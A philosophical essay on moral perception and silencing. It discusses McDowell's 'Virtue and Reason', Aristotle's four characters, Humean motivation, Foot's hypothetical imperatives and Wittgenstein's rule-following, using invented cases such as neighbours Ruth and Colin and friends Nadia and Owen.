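# Moral perception, silencing, and whether seeing what matters requires virtue

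## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral perception is the ability to recognise what a situation morally calls for without inferring it from a stated rule. Philosophers disagree about whether it is literally a kind of perception, and about who can have it. Some think that anyone with the facts and a clear head can tell what matters in a case. Others, including Aristotle, think that it takes a good character, or at least some care for the people involved. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell gave this view an influential modern form. He argued that good people see situations differently from others, and that their way of seeing is inseparable from their caring. Margaret Little later defended a related position, with more emphasis on how caring directs attention. McDowell also argued that, for a virtuous person, the reasons against doing what virtue requires stop counting as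 reasons at all, rather than merely being outweighed. Philosophers call this effect silencing.

Suppose two neighbours, Ruth and Colin, know the same facts about the woman on the fourth floor. She came home from hospital on Monday, she lives alone, and the lift has been out of order since the weekend. On Tuesday both go out to the shops. Ruth stops at the street door, thinks of the four flights of stairs, and goes back up to ask what the woman needs. Colin walks on. He is in no hurry and has nothing against her, but it doesn't occur to him that the broken lift has anything to do with his trip to the shops.

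One fact stands out to Ruth as the one that calls for action. This standing out is moral salience. Colin has all the ordinary facts, so what does he lack? He may lack a rule, such as "help neighbours who are ill", but he might well agree with that rule if someone put it to him and still not notice that it applied on Tuesday. He may instead lack concern, a lasting disposition to care about something, here the woman's welfare, that shows in feeling and action. Even if so, it is still open whether concern helped Ruth notice the lift, was part of noticing it, or came in only afterwards. It is also open whether someone or something without that concern could notice the lift by other means, such as training or a checklist.

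### Aristotle's four characters

Aristotle classified people by how their desires relate to their judgement about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* uses the everyday example of owning up to a mistake, which can be extended to the four types of character relevant here. A bookkeeper discovers that she made the error for which the whole office blames a trainee.

If she is virtuous, she tells her manager that afternoon. Staying quiet doesn't tempt her, so she has nothing to overcome. If she is continent she also tells him, after a morning of wanting badly to say nothing. An incontinent bookkeeper decides that she ought to tell, gives in to the wish to avoid a scene, and regrets it on the way home. A vicious one keeps quiet on purpose. She thinks that looking after herself is the sensible way to live, and she sleeps well. (Aristotle's own discussion of incontinence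 concentrates on bodily pleasure and anger, so the example adapts him, as modern virtue ethicists usually do.)

Aristotle distinguishes the virtuous from the continent by their desires. In *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that the temperate man and the continent man both refuse to act against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but only the continent man has bad desires. In *Incontinence compared with vice and virtue*, he likens vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and incontinence to epilepsy, which comes and goes. The incontinent man feels remorse and can recover, while the vicious man abides by his purpose without remorse. Aristotle adds that the incontinent man knows the nature of his acts and the vicious man does not.

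So Aristotle thinks bad character damages a person's ability to know. He gives his reason in the chapter *Of the uses of wisdom and prudence*. Working out how to reach a goal takes only cleverness, and a villain can have plenty of that. Practical wisdom also takes moral virtue, because reasoning about what to do starts from some view of what is good. Vice distorts that view, and the real good looks good only to a good person. The vicious bookkeeper may reason correctly from "this will protect my job" to "keep quiet", and she may know exactly what the trainee is going through, but she is wrong about what is worth having.

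The continent and incontinent characters are harder cases, and much of the dispute over whether seeing requires virtue concerns them. Does the continent bookkeeper see just what the virtuous one sees, and only struggle more to act on it? Müller, in *Neither Virtue nor Vice*, describes a reading of Aristotle on which she does, because continent and incontinent people are like the virtuous person in their reason and decisions and differ only in their non-rational desires. Müller says the main problem for this reading is that Aristotle allows practical wisdom only to the virtuous.

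In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Richard Kraut takes Aristotle to hold that the incontinent person in one way knows what she should do and in another way doesn't. Aristotle compares her with people who are asleep, mad or drunk, with students who have just begun a subject, and with actors on a stage, all of whom can say the right words. A feeling, even a weak one, has dimmed her grasp at the moment of acting. In a supplement to that entry, *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, Kraut considers a rival interpretation on which her grasp isn't dimmed and the feeling is simply stronger than the reason. He finds it difficult to defend because Aristotle says that her knowledge comes back afterwards, which would make little sense if she had never lost it. McDowell applies the idea of dimming to the continent person too.

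Requiring virtue is stricter than requiring concern. The continent bookkeeper presumably cares about the trainee, so she can see what matters if that takes only concern, but not if it takes full virtue. Colin lacks both, and he fits none of the four characters well, since he neither struggles with himself nor acts on a principle of self-interest.

### Belief, desire and motivation

A natural reply is that Colin sees the situation correctly and simply doesn't want to help. This reply rests on the Humean view, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, that belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. For example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) points out, a person can believe that an antibiotic is the best cure for an infection and feel no inclination to take it. Humeans think that moral beliefs are no different. Ruth and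 Colin could agree on everything, including that somebody ought to help, and differ only in what they want.

The most sophisticated argument for the Humean view relies on a contrast in direction of fit. If Colin believes that the lift works and then finds it dead, he should drop the belief. If he wants the lift to work and finds it dead, he has no such reason to drop the desire, and may ring the landlord. A single state that was both a belief and a desire with the same content would have to be dropped when the facts contradicted it, yet also be able to persist. Opponents of the Humean view answer that the contents can differ. One state could be both a belief that the woman ought to have help and a desire that she get it, a suggestion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Little. Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire".

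Humeans also appeal to pairs of people like the two neighbours. Two people believe that giving to famine relief is a duty; one writes a cheque to Oxfam and the other feels no pull to do so. Anti-Humeans say that the two must differ in some further belief, or that the second person has a competing motive. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle which description is correct, and examples on the other side have the same problem. Russ Shafer-Landau, who rejects the Humean view, imagines a woman who enrols in law school because she mistakenly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, and who drops out after discovering over a summer that she loves carpentry. He thinks that this belief moved her to enrol. A Humean will say that she wanted to please her parents, or wanted the prestige.

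Motivational internalism is a different thesis, about moral judgement. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it. The motivation may be faint, and depression, weakness of will or a stronger desire may defeat it. Externalists hold that the link between judgement and motivation, however reliable, is contingent and depends on a desire that most people happen to have.

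Michael Smith defends internalism by asking why motivation follows changes in moral judgement so closely. Suppose Jones, who used to protest outside an abortion clinic, comes to believe after long argument that abortion is permissible. Everyone expects her to stop protesting. Internalists explain this by the nature of moral judgement. Smith argues that externalists have to credit Jones with a general desire to do whatever is right, and he thinks it a "fetish" to care about fairness or a friend's welfare only by way of that desire. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire to be moral can include wanting to be kind, fair and honest, and that it can lead a person to want to comfort someone without ever thinking "it's the right thing to do". Smith's objection is useful even if the reply succeeds, because it distinguishes two things a good person might care about. Ruth goes back upstairs for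 the woman's sake, while a neighbour who went up in order to be a decent person would have a different concern and might notice different things.

The test case for internalism is the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements but is wholly indifferent to them. Externalists think that such people are possible. Internalists reply that the amoralist either doesn't grasp moral concepts or isn't speaking sincerely. In R. M. Hare's phrase, the insincere speaker calls the act "wrong" only in an inverted-commas sense, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a lighter sentence, tells the judge he knows what he did was wrong.

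Both theses are difficult to hold together with a third, that moral judgements are beliefs. If moral judgements are beliefs and necessarily motivate, then some beliefs seem to motivate by themselves, which the Humean view rules out. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, lists some of the responses. Externalists give up the necessary link with motivation. Others give up the Humean view, and say either that beliefs sometimes motivate by themselves or that moral judgements are a further kind of state with features of both belief and desire. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs and treat them as expressions of desire or something like it. Smith keeps all three theses but qualifies the link with motivation, so that a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or irrational.

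### Two meanings of "perception"

Some philosophers take the term "moral perception" literally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* describes someone who comes home to find a stranger hurting an elderly person for entertainment and immediately believes this is wrong. On the literal view, the experience itself justifies that belief without any inference, just as seeing a cat on the mat justifies believing it is there.

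Trained recognition is a more modest idea. A newcomer at a conservation centre learns from her supervisor which plants are Queen Anne's lace, and after enough examples the plant stands out to her. Philosophers dispute whether her visual experience has changed or only the thoughts that follow it, but either way she has learned to spot the plant. Pekka Väyrynen explains moral cases by the thoughts that follow experience. He suggests that when a person seems to see that a father's hug is good, she may be making a habitual, unnoticed inference from what she sees and the moral beliefs she already has.

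Ruth's case fits trained recognition better. She couldn't see the hospital stay from the street door, and the broken lift presumably looked the same to her as to Colin. McDowell calls the virtuous person's sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity", yet he allows that seeing a case rightly can take effort and that a skilful description can bring another person to see it. But the plant spotter needn't care about Queen Anne's lace to recognise it. If moral recognition is a trained skill of the same sort, it isn't obvious why it should require caring, and anyone who ties the two together has to explain why it does.

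### Three claims about caring and seeing

Philosophers who think that it does need concern have meant at least three things by this, and the literature often runs them together.

The mildest claim, the attention claim, is that caring makes a person notice morally relevant facts more reliably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology*, Little thinks that caring about a person gives one the right background disposition for such facts to come to mind. Humeans can accept this fairly easily, since people who want something to go well tend to pay attention to how it is going. On this claim, Colin will miss the lift more often than Ruth does, but he will notice it on some days, and a reward or a checklist might make him as reliable as she is.

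The concept claim is that a person who doesn't care cannot understand moral concepts such as cruelty or kindness for himself. He might still use the words correctly by following other people's use, much as, in Little's comparison, someone who had never seen green might use "green" correctly. Colin's understanding would then be borrowed. His use of the words would resemble Hare's inverted-commas sense, except that a borrower can be sincere. Because his verdicts could match Ruth's over a wide range of cases, a defender of the concept claim has to explain where the difference in their understanding would show. The natural place to look is new cases, where he has no one's usage to copy.

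According to the identity claim, to see a fact as morally salient is to be moved by it. Ruth's seeing that the broken lift matters and her feeling inclined to go back upstairs are one event. McDowell calls taking a fact to be the salient one an "essentially practical" state. If he is right, Colin cannot see the salience at all. Colin could learn to say, truly, that the lift is the important thing here, but he would be reporting what stands out for people like Ruth. If seeing salience is a way of knowing something, as McDowell thinks, the identity claim contradicts the Humean view. It also goes further than internalism, because an internalist can treat judgement and motivation as two states that always occur together, and can accept that the motivation may be too weak to produce any action.

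One of these claims can be true while another is false. A nurse might fall into a depression after years of devoted work. She would still understand what neglect is, as a man who has gone blind still knows what green is. She might even pick out the neglected patient from the doorway without being moved at all. Her case is consistent with the concept claim, since she once cared, and with the attention claim, which is only about what makes noticing more reliable. It is a problem for the identity claim, unless its defender insists that she no longer sees the patient's condition as salient and has only kept the ability to find it.

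That last move shows why the identity claim is the hardest of the three to test. Psychologists can test the attention claim by comparing how often people with and without concern notice a stranger's need. No such comparison could refute the identity claim, because its defender will deny that picking out the right fact amounts to seeing it as salient. The case for the identity claim must rest on an argument about what salience is.

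## A friend in trouble: McDowell on seeing and being moved

Nadia is on her way to a party she expects to enjoy when she learns that a friend is in trouble, and she spends the evening with him instead. McDowell uses a case like this in *Virtue and Reason* to explain what he thinks a good person sees, and why seeing it is enough to move her. The ordinary explanation is that Nadia cares about her friends and believes that this one could do with company. McDowell accepts this as far as it goes, but thinks it leaves out how the friend's trouble, rather than the party, came to be what counted for her that evening. In his view, that depends on a way of seeing that a plain belief with a desire added cannot replace. His argument starts with the question of what a kind person has that other people lack.

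### Kindness as knowledge

A kind person can be relied on to act kindly when the situation requires it. McDowell argues that this reliability can't be mere instinct or habit, like the behavior of a lioness defending her cubs, which we call brave only loosely. A kind person's reason for acting as he does is that the situation calls for it, so he must be aware each time that it does. He needn't think of the act as "kind", or even have a word for the virtue, as long as he thinks of it as the thing to do. But he must reliably get this right, and McDowell counts the results of a reliable sensitivity as knowledge. Kindness therefore involves at least a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of people.

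That makes the sensitivity one of the things a kind person must have. McDowell then argues that it is the whole of the virtue. If Nadia had comforted her friend so that people would think well of her, it would not have been an act of kindness. For it to be one, the need she detected must have been her entire reason for going. In that case, he says, the need completely explains why she went. Her sensitivity explains why she detected the need, so it also explains the act. And a virtue just is the state of a person that explains the acts in which the virtue shows. If he is right, a kind person's good heart is not something separate from her ability to detect need.

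The weak point is the step from "entire reason" to "complete explanation". Suppose that Owen, another friend, gets the same message. Like Nadia, he takes the friend's trouble to be a reason for going, and he has no other reason. Nadia goes. Owen fetches his coat, but then sits down and never leaves. The friend's trouble was Nadia's entire reason, since she would mention nothing else if asked why she went. Yet it can't explain why she went and Owen didn't, because it was Owen's reason too. McDowell admits this gap in his fourth footnote and returns to it in his tenth. In the fourth, he says that if someone like Owen lacks no reason, then perhaps he is in some state, lasting or temporary, that stops reasons from having their effect. Virtue would then consist of the sensitivity together with freedom from such states, not the sensitivity alone.

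McDowell also argues that no one can fully possess one virtue without possessing all of them. He starts from the idea that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct. A simple tendency to be gentle with people's feelings doesn't meet that standard. If a manager has promised the last free week in August to one employee, and another begs for it and will be very upset to be refused, the important fact is that the first employee has a right to the week. A manager with the virtue of kindness must be able to recognize this, so she needs the sensitivity to rights that belongs to fairness. Since considerations of any kind can turn up together in one situation, the same holds for every pair of virtues. McDowell concludes that "kindness" and "fairness" are names we use to sort the workings of a single ability. He doesn't claim that every situation has a satisfactory way out, or even one right answer,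 only that a virtuous person can tell what the right answer is when there is one.

This unity of the virtues makes seeing correctly very demanding, because a blind spot anywhere in someone's character could spoil her view of any case. Most people believe they know someone who is kind but rather unfair. They can keep that belief by rejecting the starting idea and treating kindness as a trait that usually leads to right conduct but sometimes needs correcting. The argument for unity also depends on the earlier one. It shows that a kind manager must be able to notice when someone's rights are at stake. It doesn't show that she must be fair unless noticing rights and being fair are the same thing, which the gap in the fourth footnote leaves in doubt.

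### A clouded view

McDowell closes the gap by denying that Owen sees what Nadia sees. If two people could have exactly the same view of a situation and only one of them acted well, that person must have had something besides the view, and virtue would not consist in seeing alone. To avoid this, McDowell has to say that nobody who fails to act fully shares the virtuous person's view. Socrates seems to have said the same and put the failure down to ignorance, which implies, paradoxically, that no one fails to act well voluntarily. McDowell prefers Aristotle's milder idea of a dimmed grasp. A desire to do something else clouds Owen's appreciation of what he perceives, though he hasn't overlooked anything. Nadia needs nothing beyond her view of the situation in order to act, so it is Owen's failure that needs explaining, and his clouded grasp explains it.

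The tenth footnote applies this account to the gap. McDowell thinks that a distracting desire prevents a person from getting the full view of her situation, and that anyone who does get it will act. This differs from the natural picture, in which she sees what to do and the desire then stops her from doing it, as a locked door might stop her on her way out.

McDowell accepts that someone can act against what he himself judges to be the better reason without any clouding of his judgement. But he thinks this applies to people who weigh reasons, and that a virtuous person in Nadia's position isn't weighing. Her friend's need silences the party as a reason. So McDowell's question about Owen is how the party could still attract him if it had stopped being a reason for him. The only answer he sees is that it had not quite stopped. The same goes for a continent person, who leaves for the friend's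 flat after a struggle.

This is a reasonable account of an Owen who wanted to go to the party. But he may have been too worn out to want to go, or depressed and as bored by the thought of the party as by everything else. Then no competing desire clouded his view, and having no reason to stay in his chair wouldn't by itself get him out of it. McDowell could say that exhaustion and depression cloud a person's view as desires do, but he gives no argument for this, and the only sign that Owen's view was defective would be that he didn't go. In the same footnote, McDowell says he means only to suggest that the puzzle about incontinence is not enough to dismiss the identification of virtue with knowledge out of hand. He adds that a full treatment would need much more.

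### From a way of living to an evening

Nadia went to her friend because she cares about her friends and knew that this one was in trouble. McDowell calls this the "core explanation" of her act. He models it on Aristotle's practical syllogism, a pattern for explaining an act by something the agent wants or values and a fact about the situation that lets her act on it. The core explanation makes Nadia's behaviour completely intelligible, but it would apply just as well to a woman who went to comfort her friend while thinking that she shouldn't, say because she had promised to sit with her sick father that night. It therefore can't show what was virtuous about Nadia's going.

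In Aristotle's view, a virtuous act comes from the agent's whole conception of how to live, and McDowell has to explain how something so broad can bear on what someone does on a single evening. Nadia cares about her friend, about the host who has been cooking since noon, and about having some fun herself, and any of these concerns might have led her to act that night. If her conception of how to live ranked these concerns, it would be easy to say why one of them prevailed. McDowell argues that no ranking drawn up in advance could fit every situation, a thesis known as uncodifiability. He appeals instead to the perception of salience. A concern leads to action through some fact about the situation, and Nadia acts from concern for her friend rather than courtesy to her host because she sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact. McDowell takes "concern" and this use of "salient" from the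 philosopher David Wiggins.

The full explanation therefore has two stages. First, Nadia's knowledge of how to live interacts with her knowledge of all the facts that might engage one of her concerns, producing a view of the evening with one fact in the foreground. Second, that fact engages the matching concern, and she goes to her friend. Facts that end up in the background still help determine which fact comes to the foreground. In McDowell's example of courage, whether virtue requires someone to face a danger depends partly on how large the danger is compared with the importance of the goal. If virtue does require it, the danger is no reason at all to run away. Similarly, if Nadia's friend had been merely bored, or the party had been her sister's wedding, a different fact might have come to the foreground.

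McDowell says more about the result of the first stage than about how it works. He says it depends on appreciating the particular case, but he offers no procedure for doing so. Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, reads him as holding that practical wisdom is a harmony of intellect and sensibility, in which what a person has learned shapes what she perceives, rather than a computation between independent parts of the mind. Nagase illustrates this ability with chess. A novice may spend a long time on the knight and the queen when the decisive piece is the rook. An expert's knowledge of strategy has taught her which pieces to look at, and she can keep improving this ability by thinking about her games, even if she could never put all of it into rules.

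The chess comparison makes the first stage less mysterious, but it has the same problem as the comparison with spotting plants. A strong player who had stopped caring whether she won could still spot the rook.

### The dispute with Philippa Foot

A Humean would happily accept the second stage of McDowell's explanation, in which a concern combines with a known fact. Philippa Foot had argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that morality needs nothing more. Her title refers to Immanuel Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because she wants something, as when we tell a traveller which train to take because we suppose she is going home, whereas a categorical imperative applies to her whatever she wants. Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, and Foot thought that no one had proved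 it.

Foot admits that we don't withdraw a moral "should" when we learn that a person doesn't care. But the same is true of etiquette. Someone who receives an invitation in the third person should answer in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take it back on learning that the member will resign tomorrow. Nobody infers from this that rules of etiquette give everyone a reason to obey them, so our use of "should" can't show that moral rules do. She finds no better proof elsewhere. A man who sees no reason to obey moral rules is a villain, but he isn't inconsistent. He needn't be irrational either, since an irrational act, in her sense, defeats the agent's own purposes.

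Foot doesn't think this degrades morality. Someone who cares about the suffering of others and wants their good, rather than a reputation for charity or the pleasant role of helper, already has the aim that belongs to charity, whether or not any law of reason commands it. Foot denies that the word "ought" can give a reason to someone who has no such aim, and thinks people who believe otherwise are trying to give the word a "magic force". She would rather people thought of themselves as volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice. She remarks that during the siege, the people of Leningrad weren't troubled by the thought that only their fellow citizens' loyalty, which might have been otherwise, stood between them and the Germans.

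On Foot's account, Colin, the neighbour who walked past the broken lift, could agree that someone should help the woman upstairs and still have no reason to help. He might agree in much the same way that an invitation calls for a formal reply.

McDowell replied in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), which Bakhurst (2022) expounds and defends in *Categorical Moral Requirements*. On this account, a person has a moral reason when she conceives of some feature of a situation as calling for a certain action. If her words have embarrassed someone, for example, that is a reason to apologise to him. Conceiving of the situation in this way can be enough to move her. She will want to apologise, but she wants to because she has seen the reason, and her desire makes sense only in light of it. So a person who isn't moved at all doesn't share her conception of the situation. For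 McDowell, to differ in attitude is to differ about which facts are salient, whereas Humeans often describe a moral disagreement as one in which two people accept the same facts and differ in their attitude to them.

McDowell and Foot agree about more than this suggests. As Wallace (1991) points out in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, McDowell holds that a person who fails to act virtuously need not be irrational. He rejects Kant's idea that correct reasoning would lead anyone to act morally, and thinks that an amoral person needs a change of character, which argument can't produce. He and Foot disagree about what such a person is missing. Foot thinks the person can have a complete view of the facts and simply not care. McDowell thinks the person's view of the facts is incomplete because he lacks the character that a good upbringing would have given him.

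One of Bakhurst's two arguments for McDowell's side, taken from D. Z. Phillips, is that a club member who finds the rules a burden can resign and no longer be bound by them, while nobody can resign from morality. This distinguishes morality from clubs, but Foot had observed that a person's conduct can also offend against etiquette even if he doesn't care about it. And the fact that a requirement still applies to someone doesn't show that it gives him a reason to comply.

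The other argument answers a Kantian complaint that McDowell's reasons are incomplete. Harry is about to lay off his employee Anthony, and Sukaina tells him that losing the job will harm Anthony. She may have to say more, for instance that Anthony has dependants and will struggle to find other work. The Kantian thinks she must also show Harry a general ground for this reason that any rational being has to accept. Bakhurst replies that such a ground would not help. He imagines Samantha, who intends to borrow money from a bank although she knows she can't repay it. A philosopher shows her that the plan involves a contradiction of the kind Kant described. She answers that the contradiction won't stop the plan from working and that she is worried about her children. Bakhurst asks why someone who doesn't mind being cruel should mind being irrational. He concludes that ordinary reasons such as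 the harm to Anthony are enough as they stand. We can deepen someone's understanding of them, for instance by explaining why human beings could not get on without promises, but we can't derive them from anything more basic. Someone who doesn't respond to them shows what McDowell calls a failure of humanity, not a mistake in reasoning.

This is a good answer to the Kantian, but Foot could use it herself. Bakhurst remarks that even a rational being has to care about being rational, which is close to Foot's own view that reasons depend on what people care about. He has shown that Sukaina's reason needs no higher backing, but not that Harry has failed to see something if he hears all about the dependants and still feels nothing. It also doesn't help much to say that the desire to act follows from seeing the reason. Wallace notes that Humeans can agree that Nadia came to want to visit her friend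 because of other things in her mind. They claim only that the explanation eventually ends in a desire she didn't reason her way into, and her general concern for her friends, which she got from her upbringing, looks like such a desire.

### Could a separate desire do the same work?

In *Virtue and Reason* McDowell states a stronger form of the Humean objection, aimed at his use of words such as "perception". The Humean argues that through a capacity for knowledge we learn how the world is, independently of what we want, whereas Nadia's desires are facts about her. If her perception of salience can move her, it must combine a desire with the plain awareness that her friend is in trouble, which moves nobody by itself. Calling this combination a perception projects her own purposes onto the world.

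McDowell grants for the sake of argument that merely being aware that someone is in trouble moves nobody to act, though he suspects this may be false when the person is a friend. But he says that seeing the friend's trouble as *the salient fact* is an essentially practical state, because salience, in his sense, can be understood only as seeing something as a reason that silences all others.

The identity claim, that seeing a fact as salient already is being moved by it, follows partly from how McDowell defines salience. But a definition alone can't establish that finding the right fact and being moved by it are the same thing. Suppose we define a "fan" as someone who follows a team's results and is elated when it wins. Nobody can then be a fan without the elation, but many people still follow the results without it. Similarly, consider a woman who has picked out her friend's trouble as the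 thing to act on, but who still feels the pull of the party as she puts on her coat. By McDowell's definition she doesn't see the trouble as salient. By most people's standards she does, since she has found the right fact and is about to act on it. McDowell's definition determines what we call her state, but not whether a person could find the right fact without caring about the friend.

The definition also doesn't establish the identity claim, because it doesn't make being moved by a reason part of seeing it as silencing all others. The tired Owen might see his friend's trouble as the only thing that counts and still stay in his chair. To rule him out, McDowell needs the claim in his tenth footnote that anyone who really has the virtuous person's view will act. He supported that claim on the grounds that a silenced consideration can't tempt anyone, but this doesn't rule out Owen, who isn't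 tempted by anything.

McDowell has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the definition. He asks the Humean to say which desire has been added to the plain awareness. Nadia's concern for her friends gives only the core explanation, which fits the woman who ought to have been with her father equally well, and it doesn't explain why the friend's trouble stood out to Nadia. Her whole conception of how to live would explain that, and McDowell agrees that this conception is something like a desire. But if no set of principles captures it, then the only way to say what it is a desire *for* is to describe how she sees particular cases, including this one. So the Humean, who wanted to break the perception of salience down into awareness and desire, can't identify the desire without mentioning perceptions of salience.

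He contrasts this with hunger. Anyone can understand hunger, whatever his outlook on life, and once we know that a man is hungry we can see why he goes to the kitchen. McDowell thinks his opponents are looking for something like hunger behind a virtuous person's acts, an appetite that an outsider could recognise and that would make the acts look rational to him. He finds it highly implausible that every one of a good person's concerns is like that, and her conception of how to live certainly isn't. To understand that conception, one must see situations as she does, or have an outlook near enough to hers to appreciate what seeing them that way would be like.

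A cruder reply is that Nadia's concern for her friend was simply her strongest desire that night. But on that view the woman who neglected her father also acted on her strongest desire, and Wallace observes that the view amounts to denying that a conception of how to live guides people's choices. He takes more seriously the Humean view that this conception is itself a general desire that regulates a person's other desires. One candidate is benevolence towards everyone. Another, proposed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is a desire to act in ways that one can justify to others on grounds that no one could reasonably reject.

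McDowell's demand that the desire be intelligible from outside seems to Wallace to prove little against this Humean. McDowell sometimes writes as though Humeans had to trace everyone's actions to the same desires, but they need only say that every action starts from some desire. At other times he writes as though people who lack the desire had to be able to understand it. Many Humeans do appeal to such desires, to explain why morality is so widespread. But a desire that only virtuous people could understand would still be a desire, and their reasoning could still start from it. Wallace finds only one reading on which McDowell really differs from his opponents. On that reading, McDowell denies what Humeans and Kantians both accept, that one can state what guides a virtuous person as a general principle or procedure before any particular case arises.

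The argument about which desire has been added therefore depends on uncodifiability, and Wallace doubts that McDowell has given good reasons to accept uncodifiability. McDowell objects to rules that someone could apply mechanically, but sophisticated Kantians don't think moral principles work that way. A principle may tell a person to be helpful and leave her to use judgement and imagination to discover what would help in a particular situation. Wallace concedes that no principle is likely to capture a person's full idea of a good life, but moral principles needn't do that, because they may simply limit how people pursue whatever life they choose. McDowell also regards trying to justify morality to people outside it as misguided, but someone who states a principle may just be trying to describe what moral people do.

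If Wallace is right, the Humean can answer McDowell's question about which desire is at work. It is the desire to act in ways that one can justify to others. But having that desire isn't enough for Nadia to see that her friend's message matters more tonight than her host's dinner. That takes judgement, and Wallace's argument doesn't settle whether someone without concern for the friend would judge as well as she does.

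Wallace also asks what would make a virtuous person's judgements rational if she has no principles to apply. He finds it hard to believe that she sees the right answer but can say nothing in its support, which is one possible reading of McDowell. He describes a driver who stops on her way home from work to help push a stranger's car out of a snowbank. She would be wrong to stop if she were taking a badly injured friend to hospital, and we expect her to be able to explain why the two cases differ. Wallace prefers to compare the virtuous person with a wine connoisseur, who has no formula for good wine but can explain what is good or bad about a particular bottle.

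He has two worries about the comparison, though he considers neither decisive. Connoisseurs are plausibly exercising reason only if they mostly agree, and in modern societies serious people disagree widely about questions such as how much to give to charity. McDowell might answer that there are many smaller communities, each of which broadly agrees about what virtue requires. But then it is unclear why one community's standards should matter to outsiders any more than an ear for twelve-tone music does, whereas morality is supposed to make demands on people who aren't yet virtuous.

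The comparison is also awkward for the identity claim. A wine taster who has given up alcohol may still be able to tell from a sip which of two wines is better, while wanting neither. She probably had to enjoy wine to learn how to judge it, but she can now judge it without enjoying it. If moral discernment is like hers, a person could keep it after losing the concern, as the depressed nurse seemed to. McDowell would say that the two abilities detect different things. The taster detects how good a wine is, while Nadia detects what the situation requires *of her*, which is harder to recognize without caring. Yet the man with Foot's third-person invitation on his desk knows what etiquette requires of him and doesn't care.

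## An outsider learning a moral word

The man with the formal invitation can look up the correct reply in a handbook. If kindness had a handbook like that, an indifferent person could use it to tell what a situation calls for. McDowell thinks no such handbook is possible. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he also argued that someone entirely outside a community's moral outlook couldn't even predict which acts its members would describe with a word such as "cruel".

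Suppose Vera, an outsider of this kind, comes to a village to study how people talk. She writes down every act they call cruel, with the fullest description she can give. She doesn't share their dislike of cruelty or try to understand it. By the end of the year she has two hundred entries. Then, on the night before her brother's wedding, a woman in the village tells him, gently and truthfully, that their late father couldn't stand the bride. Vera has to work out from her notebook whether the villagers will call this cruel.

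### Why there might be no handbook

McDowell defends uncodifiability, the thesis that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows. He cites Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and he also appeals to ordinary experience. However carefully someone drew up a code, he says, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, even if she hadn't changed her mind, because the code never quite captured what she thought.

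A father might make it a rule not to criticise his daughter in front of other people. At a family lunch she imitates her cousin's stammer, and he tells her, in front of everyone, to stop. He keeps the rule but adds an exception for when she is hurting someone. A month later she upsets her grandfather by telling him at the table that he shouldn't be driving any more. She is right, and nobody else has dared to say it, so her father keeps quiet. He could add a further clause about painful truths, but McDowell would expect that clause to fail in some later case too.

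Nobody can survey all possible codes, so this is an appeal to what seems plausible, and Wallace's doubts about it still stand. McDowell mainly argues against one reason for thinking that there must be a code even if no one has found it. Being rational means treating like cases alike, and McDowell calls it a prejudice to assume that only a principle can settle which cases are alike. On that assumption, if the father corrects his daughter at one lunch and not at the next, either some principle distinguishes the two occasions or he is just following his mood. McDowell attacks the assumption with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

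### Adding two

A teacher tells a pupil to start from 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, he can't see the problem, because to him this is going on in the same way. Nothing an ordinary pupil does before reaching 1000 proves that he has a mental mechanism that will produce 1002, though we tend to think that anyone who really understands "add 2" has one. The odd pupil did all the same things, and he too would have said he was adding 2 each time. McDowell argues that looking into one's own mind doesn't help either, because the odd pupil might have been quite sure beforehand that he would never go astray.

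McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that pupils will write 1002, but he wants to change our idea of what that confidence rests on. Assuming the hidden mechanism adds nothing, because we have no better evidence for it than for the future numbers. We rely instead on people's shared ways of responding. McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who lists among these a shared sense of humour, of "what is similar to what else", and of what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Cavell finds it terrifying that speech and sanity rest on nothing firmer. McDowell compares the feeling to vertigo, and thinks people escape from it into a comforting myth in which rules are rails that keep us on course.

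If we rely on shared responses even in arithmetic, then the father may be treating like cases alike even though he can't state a principle. Moral arguments often reach a point where one person can only say "You simply aren't seeing it." McDowell thinks she may be applying the concept correctly, supported only by an appreciation of the case that the other person lacks. He denies that she must either have a formula she hasn't managed to put into words or be deciding what to say without recognising anything. He admits that mathematics has no hard cases of this sort, and explains the difference by saying that people only partly share their moral responses.

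He also asks how anyone learns such a concept. Parents tell a child that it is cruel to pull the cat's tail or to laugh at a boy who has fallen over, and they talk a little about how the cat and the boy feel, but they don't define cruelty. Before long she says, unprompted, that it was cruel to leave a girl out of a game. McDowell argues that supposing she worked out a general formula only makes her achievement harder to understand, because she would have had to guess, from a few cases, a formula that her parents can't state. He prefers to say that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, this sort of teaching is enough to change which similarities a person is sensitive to.

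In a variation on the number series, McDowell imagines a pupil who correctly writes 1002 and 1004 but feels that the numbers no longer follow, as though habit had taken over from his reason. If Vera found a trick for predicting the villagers' verdicts, she might likewise be right every time without any sense that the acts belonged together.

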